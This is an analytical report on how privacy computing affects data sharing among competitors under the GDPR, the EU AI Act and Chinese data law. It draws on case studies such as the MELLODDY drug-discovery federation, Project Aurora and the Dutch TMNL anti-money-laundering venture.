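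The developer has to prove this with documents. Authorities will look at how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including membership inference. A developer that cannot provide these documents may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

A model that outlines tumours, trained on thousands of scans, is a good candidate. The anal cancer model needs more care, because knowing that someone's data was used to train it reveals their diagnosis. Some simpler methods fail outright, such as a program that classifies a patient by finding the most similar earlier patients. It has to store those patients' records, so sharing the program means sharing the records.

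If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict the hospitals from keeping it or passing it on. Using it on a new patient still means processing that patient's data, which the GDPR covers. If the model is not anonymous, every hospital with a copy holds personal data about the other hospitals' patients and needs a legal justification for holding it.

Publishing a model makes its anonymity harder to prove, since anyone can then attack it. Delgado Fernandez and colleagues propose publishing the finished model to address antitrust concerns, but this may create a problem with the data-protection authority.

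### Updates, encrypted shares and sealed processors

The joint report applies the same test to model updates: whether anyone can use them to extract information about a person in the training data. The report warns against assuming that updates are anonymous, so participants should answer this question when they design the system.

Judging by attack results so far, a model update that summarises many training steps on thousands of scans has a fair chance of counting as anonymous under the GDPR. An update calculated from a single batch of 64 table rows does not, because researchers have recovered such batches completely.

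This gives legal weight to the UK regulator's advice to combine federated learning with other techniques, such as secret sums and noise. But a secret sum is not anonymous if someone can subtract the other contributions from it. In an EDPB example, one company report shows that six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and another shows that five of them earn €480,000, so anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if two hospitals add up their updates, each can subtract its own from the total to find the other's.

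**Secret shares.** In secure multi-party computation, no amount of computing power can turn one party's shares back into the original data, but the parties could recover it by combining their shares. The Court has long held that data can be personal even when the information needed to identify someone is spread across several organisations. Whether the shares are personal data therefore depends largely on how likely the parties are to collude. A promise not to collude carries limited weight under the draft guidelines. The argument that the shares are not personal data would be stronger if the parties were independent organisations with conflicting interests.

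The organisation that created the shares still has the original records. By the reasoning in the SRB case, it should tell people which parties will receive shares of their data, even if none of those parties can read them.

With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted records, and its operator usually acts as the hospitals' processor. Under the draft guidelines, the records are then personal data for the operator, even if it has no key. The operator needs a processor contract, and the encryption counts as a security measure but does not exempt the processing from the GDPR.

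A cloud company that runs a trusted execution environment for the hospitals is normally a processor under the GDPR too. It would be hard to argue that the company has no means of reading the records, because the TEE.fail attack required physical access to the machine, which the company has.

If the cloud company is outside Europe, the rules on transfers also apply. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB accepted splitting data between processors in different countries as an effective extra safeguard, as long as no processor can interpret its part and the countries' authorities are not expected to work together. It could find no effective technical safeguard for a cloud service that must have the data unencrypted in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. Sealed processors fall somewhere between these two cases.

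Such safeguards only supplement a transfer contract, so they would not have helped Finland's public health institute, whose American partner could not sign the contract. Federated learning might have helped, because the institute could have trained a model in Finland and sent only the updates to the United States. If the updates were truly anonymous, the transfer rules would not have applied. The technique probably offers the most legal relief in international transfers, although it suits a study with a fixed question better than one in which researchers need to explore the records.

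### Why the bank and the retailer gain less

The hospitals exchange summaries of many patients, but the bank and the retailer exchange figures about one customer at a time, so it is much harder for their exchange to fall outside the GDPR's scope.

Through private set intersection, the bank learns which of its customers shop at the retailer, and each encrypted error that follows relates to a particular customer. When the retailer uses the finished model, it receives a prediction about someone whose name and address it knows. A method such as *Bifrost* can hide which customers match during training, but the retailer still knows whom each prediction is about.

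Removing names does not by itself make data anonymous either. Under the draft guidelines, identifying people means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently. In an EDPB example, several websites send an advertising company codes derived from visitors' devices, without names or email addresses. The company uses the codes to recognise people and choose their advertisements, so the data is personal for both the websites and the company. A code derived from a customer's email address can also be used to recognise that customer.

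Privacy computing does the most to remove the commercial objection in this case, because the bank and the retailer hardly compete, but it does little to remove the legal objection.

### Who is responsible in a federation

Hospitals that decide together what the model is for and how to train it are normally joint controllers of the training, even though none of them sees another's scans.

An organisation can be a controller of personal data without seeing it. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, even though it received only anonymous statistics about visitors. By the same reasoning, a drug company that commissions a federated study, chooses the question and receives only the finished model could be a joint controller.

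In the 2019 *Fashion ID* case, about a website with a Facebook "Like" button, the Court held that a joint controller is responsible only for the operations whose purposes and means it helps to decide. The Munich hospital would therefore share responsibility for the training but not for how Stockholm runs its archive.

The company that runs the central server is normally a processor, but it becomes a controller if it keeps the updates to improve its own product, unless they are anonymous. In Yang and colleagues' encrypted scheme, the neutral coordinator also needs a defined role and a contract.

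Privacy computing can thus add to the paperwork. It also doesn't change the rule on joint liability. Participants in a federation may find this rule harder to accept than participants in an ordinary data pool, because they cannot inspect the records their partners contribute.

### Erasing one person from a shared model

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a patient can demand erasure of her data in certain cases, for example if she withdraws her consent and no other lawful basis covers the processing. Her hospital can find and delete her record, but it is harder to remove the record's influence from the shared model already trained on it.

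If the model is anonymous, it contains no personal data and the hospital has nothing more to erase. Otherwise, the erasure request probably covers the model too, and every hospital in the federation has a copy. Article 19 requires a controller to pass the request on to those who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. As the hospitals are joint controllers, the patient can also take her request to any of them. Research is exempt if erasure would make the study's aims impossible to achieve or seriously impair them, but removing one patient among thousands will seldom have that effect.

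The reliable method is to train the model again without her record, which means that every hospital has to take part again. Subtraction works only in the simplest case. In the earlier averaging example, the smallest hospital held 1,000 of the 10,000 records and contributed 0.02 to the average of 0.44. Removing it gives

(0.44 − 0.02) / 0.9 ≈ 0.47

This removes all 1,000 of the smallest hospital's patients to erase one. It also works only after a single round, because in later rounds the other hospitals start from an average that already contains the smallest hospital's influence.

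The server could store every update and use them to reconstruct the model as it would have been without the patient's hospital. But stored updates can leak. Encrypting the updates so that the server receives only totals helps keep the patient's data secret, but makes it harder to remove because the server has no individual updates to store. The hospitals could instead keep copies of the model from earlier rounds, collect erasure requests and retrain from scratch at fixed intervals. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept the delay, since the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay".

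One participant's mistake can also affect the others. Opinion 28/2024 says that authorities may order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data, where that is proportionate. If twenty hospitals trained a model together and one had no lawful basis for processing its data, all twenty could lose the model.

### Checking for bias in data nobody may see

The EU's AI Act adds a duty that seems to have the opposite effect. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and to use data that adequately represents the people concerned. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that assess creditworthiness, but not systems that detect financial fraud. The duty could well apply to the tumour model, but probably not to the sales model.

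In a federation, nobody can look at all the training data. The joint report says participants cannot compare one source with another or check the overall quality of the data, and it calls for special procedures. The server can request statistics about each local data set, or test whether a participant's update improves the shared model. Participants can also rebalance their own data before training.

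Secret sums make part of the examination possible. For example, three hospitals could each test a tumour model on their own patients and count the tumours it misses.

| | Missed in women | Missed in men |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 45 |
| Hospital 2 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 40 |
| Hospital 3 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 40 |
| Total | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 125 (12%) |

Each hospital has too few women to rule out chance, but the hospitals can calculate combined totals without revealing their own counts. These totals show that the model fails women more often, but not why. The training data may have included too few women, or one hospital's doctors may have labelled women's scans wrongly. To find out, someone has to open the records at that hospital.

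The AI Act leaves room for such local checks. Its preamble mentions bringing algorithms to the data as a way to protect privacy, but does not relax the duty to examine the data. Article 10 also lets providers use special category data to detect and correct bias if they have no other effective way, provided that no other party gets access to it. A hospital that checks its own records and reports only totals can meet that condition more easily than a company that collects everyone's records. The provider is still legally responsible, so it has to trust checks that it cannot repeat itself. An independent auditor with access at each site could help verify these checks, but one more party would then see the records.

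### What changes for each obstacle

The table covers the legal obstacles to pooling data, plus erasure. "Removed" applies only where what leaves the organisation is anonymous.

| GDPR obstacle | Effect of privacy computing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for training | Eased | Every participant still needs one, but safeguards help in the legitimate-interest test |
| Lawful basis for disclosure | Removed for anonymous updates and models, otherwise eased | Figures about individual customers remain personal data |
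| Purpose limitation | Eased slightly | Safeguards are one of five factors, and the purpose stays the same |
| Special category data | Unchanged for local training | Hospitals still need an exception under Article 9 |
| Data minimisation | Eased | Partners receive less, but each organisation may train on as much as before |
| Notice | Unchanged for local training | People must learn of the new purpose, and of recipients even if these cannot identify anyone |
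| Roles and liability | Unchanged, sometimes harder | Joint control does not depend on seeing the data, and coordinators add contracts |
| Impact assessment | Eased | Often still necessary, but the remaining risk is lower |
| Transfers abroad | Removed for anonymous updates and models, otherwise eased | Encrypted records sent abroad still need a transfer mechanism |
| Erasure | Unchanged at the source, harder in the model | Retraining needs every participant |
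| Fines | Eased | The maximum stays the same, but a serious breach is less likely and safeguards can count in the organisation's favour |

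## Do competing organisations use privacy computing?

Some competitors train models together, most of them drug companies. Ten large drug companies ran a joint project from 2019 to 2022, and others have followed. Banks have done less. Their examples are software that one Chinese bank gives away, a simulation with invented customers, and a Dutch joint venture that closed for legal reasons. The last step of the 2019 argument was that organisations will use privacy computing. So far, that has come true mainly where a competitor's better model does little harm.

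Drug discovery shows how rivalry keeps data apart even where the GDPR hardly applies, since most of the data describes molecules rather than people. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, companies are often unwilling to share even compounds that have failed.

### MELLODDY

The MELLODDY project brought together universities, technology firms and ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. The EU and the European drug industry's association helped fund it. Each drug company had decades of results from assays, which are laboratory tests of what a compound does to a protein or a cell. A model trained on such results can predict which untested molecules are worth making.

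*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the platform worked. Patents did not yet cover most of the data, so no company would show its results to another. Together the ten companies contributed about 100 million measurements of some 20 million compounds in more than 40,000 assays. They also contributed about 2 billion rougher measurements, which helped in training but did not count in the evaluation.

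The companies split the model in two. A shared "trunk" turned the description of a molecule into an internal summary, and each company's private "head" turned that summary into predictions for its own assays. Training proceeded in steps:

1. Each company converted its molecules into lists of structural features. It removed the original structures and the names of the assays before it put the data on its own part of the platform.
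2. It calculated how the trunk and its head should change to reduce its errors, and changed the head itself.
3. It disguised the changes to the trunk with random numbers. Each pair of companies agreed on such numbers, which one added and the other subtracted, so they cancelled out in the total.
4. A central server added up the disguised changes from all ten. A further random number, known only to the companies, stopped the server from reading even the total.
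5. The companies removed that last disguise and updated their copies of the trunk.

In tests, someone who could read a company's undisguised update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company had used a particular compound, which might give away its business strategy. The total could still reveal that a company had used the compound, but not which one, as long as all ten took part in every round. If one left, a competitor could compare the totals before and after to try to work out whether that company had used it. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore suggest contracts under which members may join or leave only in groups. They rejected differential privacy because the noise it adds made the model too inaccurate.

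They also assumed that nobody would sabotage the model, because false data would hurt the saboteur's own predictions most. This assumption is reasonable only while every member cares more about having a good model than about harming its competitors' predictions.

All ten companies ended up with better models than they could train alone, but the gains were small. The project measured each gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score of 1:

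gain = (F − L) / (1 − L)

where L is the score of the company's own model and F is the score of the federated one. The typical gain was 4% for sorting molecules into active and inactive ones, and 2% for estimating how strong the effect was. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, puts the companies' starting scores on the first task between 0.6 and 0.8. A company that started at 0.70 would therefore typically have reached 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.712.

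The federated models could also make confident predictions about more kinds of molecules. The increase was 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues, 12% according to the review, and 5.5% according to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a scientist who once worked under the project's leader. The blogger points out that 5.5% of a million compounds is still 55,000, although most of the new confident predictions were that a compound would do nothing. The companies never pooled their data, so nobody knows how much more they would have gained by doing so.

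*MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the project's scientific results, reports markedly higher gains for safety tests and for tests of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. A scientist who led AstraZeneca's part in the project gives a likely reason in Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix*: many companies measure much the same things in these tests, so they can learn from one another. (Apheris sells software for federated learning, and ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity.) Extra data continued to help, but by less and less.

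The benefits were also uneven. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, says that companies that contributed a lot of data benefited little, while those that contributed a little benefited more. Large hospitals had the same experience with shared medical models. The project tried giving the companies more equal influence on the trunk, but the shared model worked better when every data point counted equally.

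MELLODDY ended on schedule in 2022. The partners published the code, and all ten companies said they aimed to use the models in their own research. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca described the project to Amsen as an experiment to understand the technology.

### Protein structures and drug properties

Several newer federations build on MELLODDY. The table shows how they stood in 2026.

| Project | Who takes part | What the model predicts | Stage |
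|---|---|---|---|
| Federated OpenFold3 Initiative | AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson, Takeda | How a drug molecule fits into a protein | Finished |
| AISB Bind | AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson | How tightly a small molecule binds to a protein | In progress |
| TuneLab | Eli Lilly and about 50 accepted applicants | How the body handles a drug, and whether a factory could make it | Running |
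| FAITE | Five companies in the pilot | Properties of antibodies and other biologic drugs | Pilot |

The first two belong to a network of nine drug companies that Apheris operates. The five companies in the OpenFold3 project further trained a public model, developed with a laboratory at Columbia University, on 20,167 private protein structures. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports a test on 1,056 structures held back from training. The share of drug molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of good predictions for the surface where the molecules meet from 35.6% to 52.1%. The work took less than ten weeks.

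These gains look much larger than MELLODDY's, but the two are hard to compare because the starting point here was a public model, whereas each MELLODDY company started from a model trained on its own data. The test structures also came from the same five companies, whose molecules the public model had not been trained on. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* adds that the shared model beat every version trained on a single partner's structures. The headline figures do not give the size of that lead, which matters most to a company deciding whether to join. All of these results come from Apheris, which sells the service.

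Accounts also differ on who benefits. Amsen wrote in April 2026 that the companies' training would improve the public tool for everyone. Apheris says on its page that the finished model belongs to the members who took part. If Apheris is right, a small biotechnology company outside the network gains nothing, and the arrangement may raise the antitrust questions that Delgado Fernandez and colleagues raised about closed alliances.

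One large company, Eli Lilly, runs TuneLab and decides who can join. It lets other firms use its models and, in return, trains those models on their data. Lilly interviews applicants and examines the rigour of their science. More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026.

A shared competitor helps explain why the companies cooperate. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies pay for open models to avoid depending on Google, whose sister company Isomorphic Labs keeps its best model private. Isomorphic says this model predicts binding better than the leading open one, according to Scientific American. A drug company that refuses to help its rivals may therefore end up buying predictions from Isomorphic, a stronger rival.

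### Banks

WeBank, where two of the 2019 paper's four authors worked, released its federated-learning software, FATE, in 2019 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. FATE supports both horizontal and vertical federated learning. WeBank has described one use in which it combined its data on small businesses with another company's invoice records to judge which businesses would repay a loan. That company did not compete with WeBank for borrowers, so the case is closer to the example of the bank and the retailer than to two competing banks. Development continued after the first release, but anyone can download FATE without reporting how they use it, so its popularity does not show how many banks rely on it.

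Money laundering gives banks a stronger reason to work together, because criminals spread payments across several banks so that no single bank sees the pattern. The 2024 survey *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* attributes the difficulty of linking this information to privacy constraints and presents privacy computing as a promising remedy.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tested privacy computing for detecting money laundering in Project Aurora. The project created artificial payment data for more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries, and included laundering schemes in the data. It compared models using data from one institution at a time with models using data from across institutions, and tested combinations of privacy techniques in four forms of collaboration. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's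 *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the project detected three times as much laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80%.

The figures are impressive for a simulation, but the researchers planted the schemes themselves, and real criminals change their methods once banks start to catch them. The simulation also did not require any bank to expose its customers or help a competitor. The BIS completed this phase in 2023 and then began a second one to work with public and private partners on the obstacles to real use.

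In a pilot, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) each supplied one year's real transactions for joint analysis, according to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*. Together they handled 9.8 billion transactions a year. Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reports that the banks considered joint monitoring technically and legally feasible after six months of trials. In July 2020 they founded a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to look for patterns that no single bank could see.

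TMNL relied on banks sending data to a common platform, so it was closer to ordinary pooling than to federated learning. It also counted on a change in the law. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) notes that the banks expected an amendment allowing collective monitoring, and the Dutch government proposed one. In 2022, the country's data-protection authority objected that the bill would make mass surveillance by banks possible. Most payments such a system examines are made by people who have done nothing wrong, and a false alarm at one bank could cause a customer problems at the others.

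TMNL was still trying to broaden its membership in November 2023, according to AML Intelligence (2023). By July 2024 the banks had decided to wind it down because they judged its model incompatible with the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* explains that the regulation allows joint investigations only under strict conditions and that TMNL's way of working lacked a legal basis.

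This is the clearest case in which competitors wanted to combine data and the law stopped them, although the law was about money laundering, not the GDPR. Privacy computing might not have prevented this outcome for TMNL. If the objection was to screening everyone's payments jointly, much of it would still apply even if the records were encrypted during the screening.

### Why few projects reach routine use

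Many academic papers study federated learning with artificially divided data, but Oldenhof and colleagues found that real deployments were much rarer. The review of health studies cited earlier found few in practical use, and there seems to be no comparable count for projects between companies. Lists of members and applicants are a poor substitute for such a count, since a company can join a pilot and never use the model.

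Computing costs are unlikely to stop a large company from using privacy computing. MELLODDY spent $1.189 million on computing in its last year, or about $119,000 per company, in an industry that spends billions to bring one drug to market. A group of small hospitals would find that harder to afford. These figures exclude staff costs.

Coordination is a bigger burden. Only a company's own staff could log in to its part of the MELLODDY platform, so outside engineers had to talk them through repairs. One company's mistake could force all the others to repeat their work. At least three companies had to review any code change for security, and the partners had to plan training around working hours in different time zones.

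They also had to make their data compatible, using common software and a jointly approved manual. This is harder for biologic drugs. Marti Head of Amgen told Amsen that companies test these drugs under different conditions and record the results in different formats, which limits how well a model works across companies.

Competitors need someone to run the central server, and each will hesitate to trust a firm that another has chosen. MELLODDY divided the job between two technology companies and hid the updates from both. It also paid an outside firm to audit the system, which every drug company then had to approve. The *Paper comment* blogger remembers the project's start as a "painful process". Besides software, Apheris sells help with contracts and approvals, which suggests that its customers find these difficult too.

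Müller and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that business collaborations in general have high failure rates. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of balancing everyone's interests. In federated learning, that balance is harder to achieve because some participants gain more than others.

### Dividing the gains

A federation could keep its large members by paying them more. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each member receives the average amount it adds across every order in which the members could have joined.

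Suppose a large, a medium and a small company can each train a model alone or with the others, and sell it to outsiders. In this invented example, the large company could earn €6 million alone, the medium one €3 million and the small one nothing. The large and medium companies could earn €12 million together, the large and small ones €9 million, and the medium and small ones €6 million. All three together could earn €18 million.

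| Order of joining | Large adds | Medium adds | Small adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Large, small, medium | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Medium, large, small | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium, small, large | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Small, large, medium | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Small, medium, large | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Each company gets €3 million more than it could earn alone, and no two of them would do better by leaving the third out. Under simpler rules, a company may have no reason to stay in the group. Equal shares would give each company €6 million, which the large one could earn alone. If the money were divided by number of records, a medium company with 15% of the records would get 0.15 × €18 million = €2.7 million, less than it could earn alone.

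For n members, the general formula for member i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v is what a group could earn.

Using the formula requires knowing what each group's model would be worth. Three members can form seven groups, but ten can form 1,023. One MELLODDY model took at least 34 hours to train, so training 1,023 of them one after another would take about four years. Researchers can estimate the value from fewer models, but most methods require access to each member's data or updates. Oldenhof and colleagues describe calculating contributions in private as "largely unexplored".

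MELLODDY's security rules conflict with this kind of measurement. To find out what a company adds, one compares a model trained with its data to one trained without it. An attacker can make the same comparison to find out which compounds the company used, so all members had to take part in every round. Each company could calculate its own score instead, but it would then need a way to prove that it hadn't inflated the score.

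Existing federations use cruder methods. Lilly chooses its partners through interviews. Apheris has proposed that members of a drug-property federation supply at least 10,000 data points for each common type of test. This would stop a company from joining with very little data, but Apheris also argues that the amount of data is a poor guide to what a member adds. A company with 10,000 results on familiar molecules may contribute less than one with 2,000 on unusual ones.

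### When a competitor's better model is a loss

None of this removes the large bank's objection in the earlier fraud example. The banks could use the Shapley value to decide how much the small bank should pay, but only if the calculation included the customers the large bank would lose, and testing the model's accuracy does not measure that loss.

The drug companies mostly avoided this problem. They feared that competitors would learn which compounds and proteins they were working on, and MELLODDY's private heads and disguised updates dealt with that. They had less reason to fear that a competitor would predict toxicity slightly better. Aled Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research partnership, told Amsen that AI might cut the first of the 10 to 20 years it takes to develop a medicine to six months.

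Some of the same companies are now helping to produce public data that their competitors can use. Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium lead Ligand-AI, a project that includes AstraZeneca and will publish new data on how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Any company may train models on the data, even if it contributed nothing. Engkvist suggested to Amsen that this might be better than more complex federated learning, because existing company data covers too narrow a range of molecules. Drug companies would probably not pay for such data if they saw every improvement in a competitor's model as a loss.

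Detecting money laundering is similar, since few people choose a bank for its skill at catching launderers. But in fraud detection, credit scoring and sales prediction, a better model can win customers directly, so a company whose model is ahead of its competitors' will usually want payment before it joins.

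## Does Chinese law produce the same silos?

China has data silos much like Europe's, but its privacy law is only one cause, and probably not the first. The best-known refusals by Chinese internet companies to share data predate that law, and the government complains of silos between its own offices. Still, Chinese law sets stricter conditions than the GDPR for passing personal data to another organisation. Since 2022 the state has tried to get organisations to exchange data by building a national market for it, and official plans give privacy computing a role in that market.

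### The Personal Information Protection Law

The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021, more than two years after Yang and colleagues published their argument, so they could not have been describing its effects. But the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, one of the two Chinese laws they cited, already required companies to get people's consent before passing on their data.

Much of the 2021 law resembles the GDPR, as the English *Translation* by Creemers and Webster (2021) shows. The table compares the rules that matter most for sharing data.

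| | Chinese law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Processing without consent | Only on listed grounds, such as a contract, a legal duty or an emergency | Also on the ground of legitimate interest |
| Passing data to another controller | Notice that names the recipient, and separate consent | Notice and any lawful basis |
| Using data for a new purpose | New consent, if the first use relied on consent | No new consent if the purposes are compatible |
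| Health data | Separate consent | Explicit consent or another exception, such as research |
| Bank account and location data | Sensitive, so separate consent | Usually ordinary personal data |
| Impact assessment | Before any disclosure to another controller | Only if a high risk is likely |
| Anonymous data | Exempt if nobody can identify the person or restore the data | Exempt if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used |
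| Maximum fine | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

If the bank and the retailer were in China and wanted to predict sales, the bank would have to tell each customer who the retailer was, what data the retailer would receive and why, and get separate consent for that disclosure. It could not refuse an account to people who said no. Article 13 waives consent where another legal ground applies, so many lawyers think separate consent is necessary only when the sharing relies on consent. But the other grounds hardly fit a sales model. A joint fraud model, which might rest on legitimate interest in the EU, would need another law to require or allow it in China.

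Chinese law would also be stricter for the two hospitals. It does not list research as a ground for processing personal data, so they would need their patients' separate consent unless another law authorised the project.

A company can hire a processor under a contract without asking for separate consent, but the processor may not use the data for its own purposes. The law also applies to privacy computing, because training a model on local records counts as handling personal data, as it does under the GDPR. The law does not mention model updates or encrypted shares, so they would be exempt only if they met its strict definition of anonymous data.

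### Exports and the Data Security Law

A company that sends personal data abroad must normally tell the people concerned who will receive it and get their separate consent. The 2021 law also requires the company to pass a government security assessment, obtain certification or sign a standard contract with the recipient. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, relaxed the second requirement. The procedure now depends on how many people's data the company has exported since 1 January of the current year.

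| Number of people | Ordinary personal data | Sensitive personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | None of the three | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to under 100,000 | None of the three | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to under 1 million | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules. Exports necessary for things like foreign purchases, hotel bookings and staff management are exempt from all three procedures. Free-trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the procedures, and companies in the zone can export any other data without them. Detailed rules on certification took effect in January 2026.

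The GDPR has no such exemption for small quantities, but it allows transfers to countries approved by the European Commission without a special contract. A hospital in Shanghai that sent 200 scans to Munich would still need a standard contract or certification despite the Chinese relaxation, because health data is sensitive.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, also covers data that has nothing to do with people. It requires the authorities to grade data by the harm its misuse could do to national security, the economy or the public. Companies need a security assessment before they export "important data", and "core data" has stricter protection. Data that identifies nobody, such as an electricity grid's load records, falls outside the GDPR, but in China it might count as important and so need an assessment before export. The 2024 rules reduced the uncertainty about what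 counts as important. A company now has to seek this assessment only if the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data is important.

### A market for data

Chinese policy treats data as a factor of production, like land, labour and capital. The main policy document, the "twenty measures" of December 2022, separates three rights that an owner would normally hold together: the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2023).

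A haulage company, for example, could keep its delivery records, let an analytics firm use them to forecast traffic, and let a platform sell the forecasts. None of them would need to own the data outright. According to Securities Times' review of the first half of 2026, *【大宗周刊】上半年，数据要素市场干了这几件大事*, the government issued trial guidelines in July for registering these rights. Later buyers can rely on the registration certificate instead of repeating the checks.

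The separation of rights makes data easier to sell but does not oblige anyone to sell it. The twenty measures call for breaking up "data monopolies", yet they also protect a company's control over data it lawfully holds. A large platform could cite that protection when it refuses a competitor access to its data.

The document uses the phrase "data silos" about public bodies, not companies. It calls for party and government offices to connect and share their data. Germany's Constitutional Court took nearly the opposite view in 1983, holding that data should be kept separate even within the state. Chinese privacy law does bind state bodies. They must act within their legal powers, and they must normally notify people, except where notice would impede their duties.

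The National Data Administration, founded in October 2023, runs the policy. One of its tools is the data exchange, a marketplace that lists data products, checks that sellers may offer them and matches sellers with buyers. *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构* (Hou and Shi, 2026), a legal study of how to regulate these exchanges, reports that China had more than 60 by early 2025. Many announced a first deal and were rarely heard of afterwards. In February 2026 the government decided that, in principle, nobody should open new exchanges.

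Hou and Shi blame the weak trade partly on legal uncertainty. Scholars still disagree about who has which rights in data, and the Data Security Law requires intermediaries to ask where data came from, verify both parties' identities and keep records. The cost of these checks can discourage companies from using an exchange. They also point to Arrow's problem, which is that buyers cannot judge information before they see it. This problem was not created by privacy law.

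### Trusted data spaces

A trusted data space is a shared system in which organisations use one another's data under agreed rules. The National Data Administration's *可信数据空间发展行动计划（2024—2028年）* (2024), an action plan, calls for more than 100 of them by 2028. Companies, industries and cities are to build most of them, and the plan also mentions spaces for personal data and for data that crosses borders. In outline, a space works as follows:

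1. An operator verifies the participants and the data they offer.
2. Each provider lists its data in a common catalogue and decides who may use it and how.
3. Users work with the data through controlled tools, which can block uses that the provider has not allowed.
4. The system records each use, and participants divide the income according to their contributions.

Privacy computing is one of the tools in step 3. The plan lists federated learning, secure multi-party computation and trusted execution environments as common methods, and calls for research to improve them. The twenty measures had already included this approach as a way to open public data. Under them, government bodies should offer models and answers to queries while the raw records stay where they are, so that data is "available but not visible".

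However, a space can also use a "sandbox" (an isolated area in which a user analyses the data) or software that monitors compliance with the provider's conditions. Privacy computing is therefore an official part of the market, but not every exchange of data has to use it. The plan also requires participants to obey the privacy and data-security laws, so joining a space does not replace a customer's consent.

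The first two-year pilots began in 2025. By 22 November 2026 they covered 13 cities, 22 industries and 28 companies, and had produced 457 high-quality datasets and 136 specialised AI models, according to *我国首批可信数据空间创新发展试点取得阶段性进展* (Liu and Sheng, 2026). Their report for the state broadcaster does not include the number of finished spaces.

The number of datasets looks low beside the official requirements. *2025年可信数据空间创新发展试点项目要素条件*, the conditions for the pilots, requires the operator of each company space to open at least 20 datasets. For 28 companies, that would be 560, more than all the pilots together had produced. But the pilots had time left, and some of the datasets they opened may not have counted as "high-quality".

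The example in Liu and Sheng's report is a Shanghai transport hub used by more than 1.1 million people a day. Metro, bus and taxi information used to be scattered across separate systems, and passengers can now see it in one app. This is useful, but it gives little evidence about whether two banks would share fraud records. The pilots leave out the plan's separate category of personal data spaces, which officials are meant to explore cautiously.

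A second round of pilots, announced in November 2026, focuses on data for training and using AI. Liu and Sheng (2026) report in *国家数据局：开展新一批可信数据空间创新发展试点* that participants will test charging by results or by tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. Charging by results could reward useful data better than charging by volume, but participants would still have to agree on how much each dataset contributed to the result.

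*'Trusted Data Spaces'*, an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes the plan as a way to strengthen national control over data as well as to remove barriers to sharing. Both aims appear in the action plan, which gives government supervisors a formal role in the system.

### Do companies and ministries share more?

The National Data Administration estimated that China's data market grew by over 30% in 2024, to more than 160 billion yuan, according to *China’s Data Market Transaction Volume Grew by Over 30% Year-on-Year Last Year* (2025). Trade on exchanges doubled, but the announcement does not include a total for it.

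Beijing's exchange had recorded almost 10 billion yuan of transactions since it opened, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025). Even if all these transactions had taken place in 2024, they would have been only about 6% of that year's national market. Sales figures include finished data products from specialist vendors, so they do not show whether competitors are combining records to train models.

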